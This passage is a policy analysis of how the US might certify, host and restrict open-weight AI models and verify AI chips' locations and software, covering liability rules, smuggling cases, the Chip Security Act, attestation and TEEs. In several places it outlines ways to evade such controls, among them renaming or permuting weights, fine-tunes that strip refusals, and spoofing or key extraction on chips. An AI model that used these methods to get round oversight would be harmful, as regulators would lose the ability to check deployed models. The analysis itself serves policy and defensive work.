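MacCarthy's July proposal would test every model, but it explicitly requires cloud providers, GitHub and Hugging Face to check certificates only for foreign models. By August he wanted compliance to be a condition of access to the American market for all models, "open and closed, foreign and domestic".

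Chinese developers might refuse to take part in testing. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban* responds that China already requires foreign and domestic developers to submit models to its internet regulator before offering them to the public. That makes it harder for China to object to testing in principle, although China's review covers political and other content controls, not biological weapons.

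Under a liability rule, the hosting service, rather than the government, would decide in advance which models are safe, and it would pay if it was wrong. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the White House considered an executive order in 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee security and accepted liability for a breach. Officials who feared it would stifle innovation stopped it. The account comes from a single unnamed source, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to Axios.

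The order would have depended on the model's origin, and it might have amounted to a ban. Fedasiuk notes that no certification can guarantee that even a mid-sized model has no backdoor, so no careful company could honestly give the guarantee. A large cloud company with much to lose would probably stop offering Chinese models, while a small one with few assets might take the risk. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warns in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* that frightening the largest cloud companies away from Chinese models would drive start-ups to "sketchier providers".

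Fedasiuk proposes a version that could apply to all models, in which Congress would extend existing software liability law to companies that distribute models. He leaves open what checks a hosting service would have to make to avoid liability, and how it would share responsibility with the developer. How the rule would work depends on these details. Services would run a standard test if that were enough to avoid liability, but would drop risky models or buy insurance if they were liable regardless.

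The federal government's review of AI models has not made certification a condition of hosting. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* explains that President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework and specified that the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or advance clearance. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models. MacCarthy considers it voluntary in name only, because the government could threaten export controls against a company that refused. The framework's text was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) listed which models it covers as one of the unanswered questions.

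The restrictions that the government did adopt work differently. On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products and related third-party services from their systems, according to *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology, American startups are picking up the bill* (Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review. That order singles out products by origin and binds the agencies as customers. The November rule on remote access restricts customers rather than models, so an American hosting service can still run K3 for an American customer.

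### Whether bad actors need legitimate services

Amodei argued in July that banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would miss the bad actors. It would instead affect customers like Lindy.ai, a San Francisco start-up that makes AI assistants. Li reports that Lindy.ai cut the cost of running its models to a tenth by moving from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek.

In an August article in Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy answers a broader version of this argument, without naming Amodei. The journalist Tony Peng had written that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy replies that bad actors would still have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and "those services can be reached by a US ban". He compares Peng's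 objection to "if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns", a slogan that has not stopped governments from banning guns.

Amodei and MacCarthy are discussing different rules. Amodei rejects a ban on use by American businesses, whereas MacCarthy wants to stop anyone from distributing or hosting models that have failed a safety test. Amodei also supports mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, so they disagree less than they seem to.

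Criminals can be customers of legitimate businesses, so safeguards at those businesses could restrain some of them, though Amodei is right that a rule for law-abiding users does not restrain people who break the law. Holding K3's weights takes about 16 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and most criminals would find it easier to rent those or pay a hosting service than to buy them. Google has also discovered malware that queries Qwen during an intrusion. If such queries go to a hosting service, that service could filter them or close the account.

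MacCarthy overstates how much bad actors depend on American companies. Fedasiuk notes that DeepSeek and Qwen are available from dozens of mirrors (sites that hold copies of the same files) and other platforms. People can also keep copies they downloaded before a ban, and smaller models can run on a user's own hardware. MacCarthy also treats repositories and rented servers alike. A repository can read the file it is asked to publish, but a compute provider normally can't tell which model a customer has installed. To comply with a law against renting out servers for a banned model, Amazon would need some way to know that a customer was running it.

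His comparison with guns is also weaker than it seems, since a gun is a physical object, while a model can be copied for almost nothing. Copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images, which he also mentions, are closer comparisons because they involve files. Laws against sharing those files have not eliminated them but do keep them off mainstream services. Casper and colleagues similarly expect that withdrawing a model from services can make it much less accessible, though nothing reliably prevents people from using and sharing existing copies.

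A hosting rule would therefore work best against people who want a convenient service and will not go to much trouble. MacCarthy accepts that it would have little effect on hosts and customers outside American jurisdiction, and proposes cooperation with China to reach them. Amodei also writes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons.

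### A renamed copy, a fine-tuned variant and a security researcher

Suppose auditors refuse to certify a model called Alpha, and someone uploads it to a repository as Beta. If only the name has changed, the file's hash matches Alpha's and the repository can reject it automatically. But changing a single parameter, or compressing the weights to save memory, produces a different hash. A blacklist of refused files would then miss Beta, but a register of approved files would still exclude it because no auditor has certified it.

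If the scheme exempts less capable models, the uploader can claim that Beta is one of them. The repository could then compare a sample of Beta's weights with Alpha's, but an uploader can rearrange a network's internal units, which changes the positions of the weights without changing the model's answers. Comparing the two models' answers to a fixed set of questions would be harder to fool but more expensive. Casper and colleagues list methods for tracing models as an unsolved technical problem in open-weight safety. A filter at a hosting service avoids this problem because it screens Beta's prompts and answers whatever the model is called.

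Fine-tuned variants are harder to certify because each one is a different model. If a variant inherits the original's certificate, someone can take an approved model, remove its refusals and upload the result as approved. If every variant needs its own certificate, auditors cannot keep up. Developers have made more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen alone, according to Just Security. If 100 auditors each tested one a day for 250 days a year, they would need at least eight years. And if variants of a rejected model are automatically rejected too, a developer who makes that model safer cannot publish the improved version.

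A repository could run a short automated test on every fine-tuned variant and save the full test for capable models that many people download. The short test would catch the crudest cases, such as a model advertised as having no refusals. If a hosting service runs the variant itself, its filter can block some of the requests that the model no longer refuses, but that protection is lost when someone downloads the variant and runs it elsewhere.

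Screening models also need to let legitimate security researchers through. A researcher who asks a model to find a way into a client's server may write the same prompt as a criminal, and a filter that receives only the text cannot tell the two apart. Hugging Face found in July that a closed model's guardrails could mistake the investigation of an attack for an attack.

A hosting service could solve part of this problem by verifying that the researcher works for a security company, asking for evidence that the client has agreed to the test, and then applying a looser filter to that account while watching it more closely. These checks share the weaknesses of customer identification, since criminals can forge a client's permission or steal a verified account. They also favour established companies over independent researchers, who may have no employer to vouch for them.

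Certification could affect defenders too. Hugging Face could finish its investigation because it was able to run GLM 5.2 on its own machines. If a rule had kept that model off repositories for complying too readily with requests about hacking, Hugging Face might not have had a copy when it needed one. A rule could allow verified security teams to download models that fail the public test, but if one copy leaked, anyone could use it.

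## Verifying where a chip is

Export rules often depend on where a chip operates, but sellers usually don't know where a chip is after they sell it. Location verification estimates a chip's location by timing its replies to signals from servers at known places. Its main use would be to detect smuggled chips, which customer identification can miss because they may never appear in a law-abiding provider's records. Location verification works the same way whatever model the chip runs and wherever that model comes from.

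### How signal delay limits distance

A basic check has four steps:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted machine at a known place, sends the chip a random number called a challenge.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that is unique to it and returns the signature.
3. The server confirms that the signature belongs to that chip.
4. The server measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply, and converts it into a maximum distance.

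The signature shows which chip answered. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot record one answer and replay it later.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The signal has to go there and back, so

maximum distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds gives a maximum distance of 200,000 km/s × 0.01 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km, and each further millisecond adds 100 km. The chip is usually much closer than the maximum, because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment delays signals and the chip needs time to sign.

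An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply. Making it seem nearer is much harder, because the chip cannot sign the server's number before it arrives, and the signal cannot travel faster than light. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, therefore call round-trip time "one-sided evidence". A quick reply proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one does not prove that it is far away. So a regulator would have to ask owners to show that their chips are close to an approved place. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in a Chinese data centre, because they are all well over 1,000 km away. For a server in Hanoi, less than 200 km from the Chinese border, the reply would have to arrive within about one millisecond to rule that out.

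Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that an owner with a fast private fibre link could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This is a problem if the server estimates distance from the usual speed of internet traffic. Suppose replies from a city 1,000 km away normally take 20 milliseconds. A chip there with a direct private line could answer in little more than 10, and the server would place it about 500 km away. The maximum distance calculated from the speed of light in fibre, about 1,000 km, would still be correct. Radio signals travel faster, at nearly 300,000 km per second, so a very cautious verifier would use that speed and get a maximum of about 1,500 km.

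Using several servers narrows the area. Each reply gives a circle around one server, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Extra delay only enlarges the circles, so the result is less precise but still correct. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes another approach, which calculates the most likely location from past measurements. This can be more precise, but an owner could shift the result by adding different delays for different servers.

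Satellite positioning is much more accurate than signal delay, usually to between 3 and 100 metres. But GPS receivers need a clear signal from the satellites, which they may not get inside a data centre, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Equipment that costs about $200 can also feed a receiver a false signal. Locating a chip from nearby phone masts or wireless routers is similarly insecure and would typically require adding an antenna. Signal delay is accurate only to between about 10 and 1,000 km, but that is often enough to tell which country a chip is in.

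### Tests of location and identity

Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version already works on Nvidia's H100 chips. *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's defence of the bill of that name, estimates that the method can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 km). That distance corresponds to a round trip of 0.8 milliseconds, so almost every data centre would need a landmark server nearby.

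Alpay and Alpay got similar accuracy in an experiment with rented chips. They used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices around the world. The machine containing an Nvidia B200 replied to 169 of these devices. One reply was impossibly fast for the device's listed location, so they discarded it. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre where the provider said it was, and ruled out all 11 false locations. The fastest reply took 0.79 milliseconds. For an older V100 chip, with the nearest reliable device further away, the error was up to 270 km.

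In an earlier test without nearby servers, Alpay and Alpay measured delays from a machine in Sofia to 30 servers, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. This ruled out nine false locations, including New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik. In all these tests, the researchers timed the host machine's network traffic rather than a signed reply from the chip. Nobody was trying to deceive them, so the results show how precise the measurements can be but not how well they would work against a smuggler.

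Nvidia announced its own location-checking software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers can install it to work out from network delay which country a chip is in, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, which relays a Reuters report. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use the software, and would check customers' sites after delivery. By then the software covered more than 100,000 graphics processors.

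Fleet Intelligence still depends on customers to install it, which a cloud company will do if it wants to pass an audit but a smuggler will not. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes the technology site TechCrunch as saying the software sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips on its own.

All these systems must also identify the chip that is responding. If an attacker copied a chip's secret key into another device, that device could respond from Malaysia while the real chip ran in China. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences. Their program makes a chip's cores race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip. The server sends a new starting number each time,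 which changes the race, so the owner cannot reuse an old result. The manufacturer would record each chip's results before selling it.

Tee and Happel tested this on 24 Nvidia H200s. The program identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run, and 100% of the time when they used the better match from two runs. That is a good result for a first test, but a real system would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips, including after they have been transported and at different temperatures.

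The larger problem is that each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while the location check depends on milliseconds. If an owner could make the run 1% faster, perhaps by overclocking the chip, the 29 milliseconds saved would hide a move of up to 2,900 km. Tee and Happel acknowledge that the method is secure only if nobody can speed up the program or simulate the chip. For now, fingerprints are better suited to confirming a chip's identity than to measuring its distance.

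### How many chips reach China

A commonly cited estimate is that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund values them at $5 billion to $7 billion. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, says they would make up about 10% of China's capacity for training models and 6% of its capacity for running them. Higher estimates put the shares at 40% and 30%. No one can count hidden chips directly, and with estimates this far apart, smuggling could be either a modest supplement to China's supply or one of its main sources.

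According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. Those networks alone would account for more than $800 million, though not necessarily in one year. Rounds's bill, which the Senate has passed, would pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines that result from their information.

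Prosecutions provide more detailed evidence, although charges are not proof. Prosecutors have brought two large cases besides the one involving the $160 million network that the Justice Department said it had broken up in December 2025. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes charges in November 2025 over chips that allegedly went to China through Thailand and Malaysia, and charges in March 2026 over chips worth billions of dollars.

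The March case concerns three men connected with Super Micro, an American server maker, including a co-founder. Prosecutors say they sent servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas, which had manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, to deceive inspectors. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant also allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during an inspection.

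Other cases are still under investigation. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said in November 2026 that Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Singapore-based Megaspeed is under US criminal investigation for alleged smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with export laws and will cooperate.

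Nvidia disputes how much this matters. In an October statement quoted by Infobae, the company called the diversion found by authorities and journalists insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. According to Zougla's *Nvidia*, a Greek news report, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed Nvidia systems were reaching China illegally. He denied that the company had knowingly sold restricted chips to customers it suspected of diverting them. Nvidia's October comparison covers only known cases, so it does not refute the higher estimates, which try to include undetected chips.

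### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported AI chips have been diverted. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

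In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed chips and supports the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review and adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. The industry's doubts are less convincing now that Nvidia requires some customers to use tracking software.

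The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, gives the vote as 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote, which produces no count. Both sources report support from both parties.

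The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, according to the committee's text as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical reading by a blogger without legal training. The mechanism need not be in the chip. The department would choose among the permitted methods, which include signal-based checks and periodic audits at the customer's site. Newsroom America also lists attestations by companies. The Act could therefore produce a worldwide system of signal checks, or little more than signed statements and occasional visits.

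Supporters and opponents also disagree about whether the Act forbids kill switches, which disable a chip remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says it "explicitly forbids" them. However, the clause it quotes only prevents anyone from interpreting the Act as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) So the Commerce Department could not claim that the Act obliges manufacturers to install a kill switch, but a manufacturer could still add one voluntarily, and Congress could require one in another law.

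Foster wants such a law. According to Reuters, his original plan in 2025 would have prevented unlicensed chips from starting up. He now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify the licence before connecting. If the Chip Security Act passed in its current form, its requirements could make it possible to detect that a chip was in the wrong country but would not disable the chip.

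By July 2026 senators planned to include the bill in the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. In November, the Megaspeed investigation and the revelation of Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, over which he briefly lost his job, increased support for it. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the defence bill. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the texts had changed very little. She describes this one as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which suggests that it still allows a choice of methods. When she wrote on 4 December, Congress had not released the final text and the bill was not yet law.

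### Silent chips, stolen keys and unknown users

A chip can respond to a signal check only when it has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald note that these checks therefore cannot track a chip through shipping and storage, when smugglers may divert it. Smugglers can also run chips on an isolated network that never responds to outside signals.

A chip may fail to report its location for many innocent reasons. Some secure data centres deliberately have no outside connection, and chips break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 advanced Nvidia chips in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year. There would be little reason for suspicion if that many stopped reporting one by one over a year, but there would be good reason to investigate if 2,000 chips from one shipment never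 reported.

Supporters reply that a check can be useful even if it doesn't solve the problem on its own. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that isolated facilities could use audits or certificates instead of signals. IAPS recommends keeping a central register of chips, with their owners and approved locations, so that regulators know which chips should be reporting. They could then notice when a smuggled chip fails to report, which they would otherwise miss, and investigators could concentrate on operators with many missing reports. Somebody would still have to visit the site to find out why the chips aren't reporting.

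Key extraction is a threat mainly from well-equipped attackers. Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might recover its key with a focused ion beam or a laser-scanning microscope. Nvidia did not design its key protection to withstand such attacks. Because each chip has its own key, smugglers would have to repeat the work for every chip they wanted to disguise, unless they found a flaw that exposed many keys at once. IAPS thinks that combining signal checks with a register would probably make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state groups.

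One defence is to seal the AI chip and a secure processor in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tries to get at the key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that this would take one to two years to develop, and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. Attackers could also take over a landmark server and falsify its measurements. Measurements from other servers might contradict the false result, if enough of them were nearby.

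Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that a chip's location reveals little about who benefits from it. A processor in Singapore might run services for an American company or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is true, and more accurate measurements would not help. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad pass every location check, which is why the American government adopted a separate rule on remote access. But the objection doesn't apply to smuggling, where the chip's presence in China is itself the violation.

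Hoefer also objects that tracking would create new openings for hackers and burden honest companies while smugglers carried on. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the checks could use secure channels that chips already have, and would reveal a rough location but not the model or data. Companies would keep the location records and report to the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. These replies depend on how well manufacturers write the software, since any new function can contain mistakes. The fear that tracking would lead to backdoors or kill switches is a separate concern about other functions that might be added to chips.

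The expense seems manageable. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop, and that the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Infobae reports that in September the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found signals to be the cheapest of the bill's options. Supporters also argue that reliable checks would let the United States sell chips to countries it might otherwise restrict because of the smuggling risk. Those sales would compensate honest companies for some of the burden, but only if the government loosened its controls. In November it tightened them by adding licence requirements for several countries in South-East Asia.

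### Inspecting and counting chips

If a chip does not respond, inspectors can visit the site to check whether it is there. In the procedure that Avellar and Grunewald describe, the company first submits its export licence, a list of serial numbers and a plan of the facility. Inspectors then compare a random sample of chips with the list, photograph them and report any discrepancies. The Super Micro charges show that reading labels is not enough. Inspectors should also verify the identity of the people who meet them on site, look for signs of moved labels and check that the equipment works. The best test would be to have a powered-on chip sign a challenge with its key, which a replica could not do.

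Audits also work better unannounced. Rehman criticises the committee's text for requiring only "periodic" audits, because a company that knows the date can prepare. For example, a smuggler could borrow working chips for the day. Those chips would pass a count but fail a check of serial numbers and keys.

Avellar and Grunewald compare inspection with cheaper alternatives. Their ratings are judgements, not measurements.

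| Method | What happens | How an owner could cheat | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | An auditor follows chips through invoices and shipping records | Forge papers or hide behind other companies | Low |
| Video walkthrough | Staff carry a camera wherever the auditor directs | Show a synthetic video | Medium |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors examine chips and serial numbers | Install replicas or swap labels | High |
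| Random return request | The owner sends named chips to an American embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours | Send a replica or a relabelled chip | High |
| Signal delay | The chip answers landmark servers | Extract its key or take over a server | High |

Return requests save inspectors from having to travel. The deadline is short so that an owner has little time to bring a chip back from another country. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake chip, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of smuggling, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

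Inspectors can learn a lot from a small sample. If an owner has diverted 10% of a large stock, the chance that a random sample of 30 includes at least one missing chip is

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96.

If only 1% of the chips are missing, the inspectors need a sample of about 300 for a similar chance of finding one. Sampling is therefore good at detecting the diversion of whole shipments but poor at catching an owner who secretly sells a few chips. It also works only if the inspectors choose the chips themselves from an accurate list.

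The shortage of inspectors is harder to overcome. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for it in the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald expect that even this would not fully close the gap. They propose that BIS accredit private auditors, though no system for doing so exists yet. They would use signal checks continuously, follow up anomalies by video, and save visits for the riskiest exports and cases still unexplained.

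Even a thorough inspector sees only the sites on the list. Avellar and Grunewald note that international nuclear inspectors, who relied heavily on checking declared facilities, failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. An inspector in Malaysia can find out that 2,000 chips are missing, but locating them in China would take intelligence work, an informant or a signal from the chips.

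## Proving what software and model a chip is running

An inspector can confirm that every chip is in the right building without knowing what the chips are running. In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement about its hardware and software, and someone elsewhere checks it without relying on the operator's word. The chip can sign with the same secret key it uses to prove its identity in a location check. Cloud companies already use attestation to reassure customers. A regulator could use it to check that a data centre is running a tested model behind a filter, and the check would work the same way for Chinese and American models.

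### From a key in the chip to a signed report

Suppose a regulator wants to confirm that a server is running a particular open-weight model with a particular filter. Attestation would take four steps:

1. **Key.** The manufacturer fixes a secret key in the chip and issues a certificate that lets anyone recognise the key's signatures. Nvidia fuses such keys into its H100 when it makes the chip, as Ansari describes.
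2. **Measurement.** When the machine starts, each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before running it. The chip's built-in code measures the firmware, the firmware measures the operating system, and so on up to the program that loads the model, which measures the filter and the weights.
3. **Signed report.** The regulator sends a random number, as in a location check, and the chip signs it together with the measurements.
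4. **Comparison.** The regulator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the measurements against a list of approved ones.

If the operator removes a line from the filter, the filter's hash no longer matches the list. The altered filter cannot hide the change, because the layer below measured the filter before it started. The chain depends on the lowest layer and the key, so manufacturers put both in hardware.

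Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tie the signed report to a single answer. Their report contains two values:

m = hash(program) and d = hash(prompt, answer)

Anyone who has the public program, the prompt and the answer can recalculate both. In simulated attacks, the check detected all 10 changes to the filter's code, all 100 changes to the report and all 100 changes to the answer. Producing a report took about a tenth of a second.

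A chip could also sign its own usage counts. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* proposes this as a way to prove how much compute a training run used. Signed counts would also make it harder for an owner to feed false readings to a workload classifier, provided the counters were in a protected part of the chip.

A signed report describes only what the machine had loaded at the time, and the owner might load a different model afterwards. Harack and colleagues suggest that the hardware could keep a permanent log of every loaded model's fingerprint. They also propose surprise challenges, in which a chip has about 50 milliseconds to finish a calculation that needs the declared model in memory. Loading a large model takes at least several seconds, so a chip running something else could not switch in time, even if the owner had extracted the chip's key. The verifier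 would have to challenge all the declared chips at once to stop them from answering for each other. Nobody has designed a suitable calculation yet, and the challenges would not cover chips that the owner never declared.

### Trusted execution environments and Nvidia's chips

On an ordinary server, whoever administers the machine can read its memory, including customers' prompts and the model's weights. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor designed to prevent this. Data enters and leaves it encrypted, and software outside it, including the operating system, cannot read what is inside. Engineers call this confidential computing. Customers use attestation to confirm that the TEE is genuine before they send it any data.

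The protection slows models only slightly. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that a confidential GPU runs a Llama model with 8 billion parameters less than 7% slower, and one with 70 billion at close to full speed. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes a chat system that keeps messages encrypted until they reach an attested environment with an H100. The added delay was negligible for models the size of Qwen-32B or larger.

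Relying on earlier research, Ansari wrote in April 2026 that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs spread over several GPUs. If so, it could not have protected a model like Kimi K3, whose weights fill about 16 B200s. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin NVL72 system, which it describes as in full production, extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. According to VentureBeat, the system encrypts every connection between these chips.

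One rack is enough to run K3, but a frontier training run needs hundreds. One challenge listed in an Nvidia talk at the Confidential Computing Summit in June 2026 was attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single trusted system.

Several smaller companies already sell confidential inference, and Microsoft's Azure has a preview version. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) found in September that four of the largest services, Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI, did not offer attested inference through their APIs. He attributes this to the companies' product decisions rather than missing technology, and thinks they could comply within two or three years if the law required it.

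### When the owner holds the machine

Attestation is weaker if the person being checked can open the server. In October 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access could defeat the protection in current Intel and AMD server processors. Nvidia's GPU attestation relies on those processors, and SecurityWeek reports that the researchers broke that attestation too. Intel (2025) responded that its protection does not cover such physical attacks, and AMD took the same position.

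That exclusion is reasonable for a bank that rents from a guarded data centre, because a cloud company has little to gain from attacking its own machines. It matters much more to a regulator checking on the company that owns the machines. Attestation is therefore better evidence about a tenant, who never touches the hardware, than about an owner.

Ansari sees a substantial but narrowing gap between commercial attestation and a version that could resist a state with physical access. He points to the repeated flaws that researchers found in SGX, an earlier Intel design. He thinks the hardware can be breakable as long as tampering leaves evidence for inspectors, as in nuclear verification. Harack and colleagues leave open whether the keys in existing chips are secure enough or need extra physical protection.

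Zero-knowledge proofs let an operator prove mathematically that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the weights or the prompt, which could remove the need to trust the chip. Researchers have demonstrated them for small models, but Ansari estimates that for frontier models the extra computing and delay would be orders of magnitude beyond what is commercially viable.

### A safety certificate for every model

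In 2026 an online essay, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposed that GPUs should refuse to load any model without proof that it meets a safety standard. It compared this proof to the certificate a website presents to a browser. The essay suggested putting the check in CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI programs use to run on the company's GPUs, because new GPUs generally need a recent version of it.

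The analogy with website certificates fails in two ways. An ordinary certificate confirms that whoever holds a cryptographic key controls a web address, which lets the browser set up an encrypted connection, but fraudulent sites have certificates too, so it does not show that the site is honest. The browser also protects a visitor who wants protection, whereas a GPU's owner may want to get round the check.

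A chip would also have trouble recognising a model. Weights reach it as blocks of numbers, often spread over many chips, and nothing in the numbers distinguishes them from other data, such as weather records. The chip would have to rely on the software running on it to identify the weights, or reject all unapproved data. A chip that accepted only approved weights could not be used for training, because training changes the weights at every step.

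If engineers solved these problems, they could give each chip a list of approved fingerprints (hashes of model weights). The chip could accept only exact matches, or also accept any model derived from an approved one.

| Model | Exact match required | Descendants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| An approved model | Loads | Loads |
| The same model with one weight changed | Refused | Loads |
| A law firm's harmless fine-tune | Refused | Loads |
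| A fine-tune that removes the refusals | Refused | Loads |
| An unknown model | Refused | Refused |

Any change to the weights changes the fingerprint, so an exact list would block the law firm's model, along with any unknown model, whether a student's experiment or something dangerous. Allowing models derived from approved ones would let ordinary research continue but, as with certificates for hosted models, would also let in the altered models that the scheme is meant to stop. Under either version, a user could still load an approved model and get answers to any prompts that got past its refusals.

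A fingerprint shows which model is on the chip, not whether the model is safe. The essay acknowledges this and proposes using integrity as a stand-in for safety. The chip would run only original models, because laboratories usually release them with reasonable safeguards. But the DeepSeek model that complied with nearly all the jailbreak requests in the American government's 2025 tests was an original. An integrity rule would allow that model and block a version that someone had modified to make it safer.

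The proposal would spare researchers by limiting the requirement to dangerously capable models, such as those at or above ASL-3, a level in Anthropic's scale of AI risk. The chip would then need a way to estimate how capable an unknown model is. It could count the parameters, which is a rough guide at best, or rely on the owner's description.

A more promising way to admit harmless fine-tunes is to attest the fine-tuning itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that a developer could use a TEE to prove which dataset it used without showing the data to the verifier. A regulator might then approve a variant if its training data passed a check. But the check would have to be very thorough. Gomes reports that a few examples are enough to remove a model's safeguards, and these would be easy to hide in a large set of legal documents.

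Owners could modify the check if it ran in software, so a reader who replied to the essay suggested building it into the chip, as Apple does to stop its devices from running software it hasn't signed. Apple has enforced this rule for years, but its customers mostly install finished programs, while Nvidia's customers constantly write their own. Nvidia also has little commercial reason to limit which models its chips will run, and the essay's author considers incentives and industry agreement harder problems than the engineering.

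Approved lists work when the operator wants to follow them. Microsoft's confidential inference service publishes a policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model), according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Microsoft chooses what to run, and customers can verify that the service matches the policy.

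### The missing test of safety

A certificate could record a test result as well as a fingerprint. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system that runs a safety benchmark inside a TEE and signs the result, so a developer can prove its model's score without handing over the weights. The researchers tested it with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their TEE ran on ordinary processors, which made the test about 100 times slower and 22 times more expensive than on a GPU. Confidential GPUs should remove most of the extra time and cost. In September Ansari found that none of the three large services with evaluation tools signed the results.

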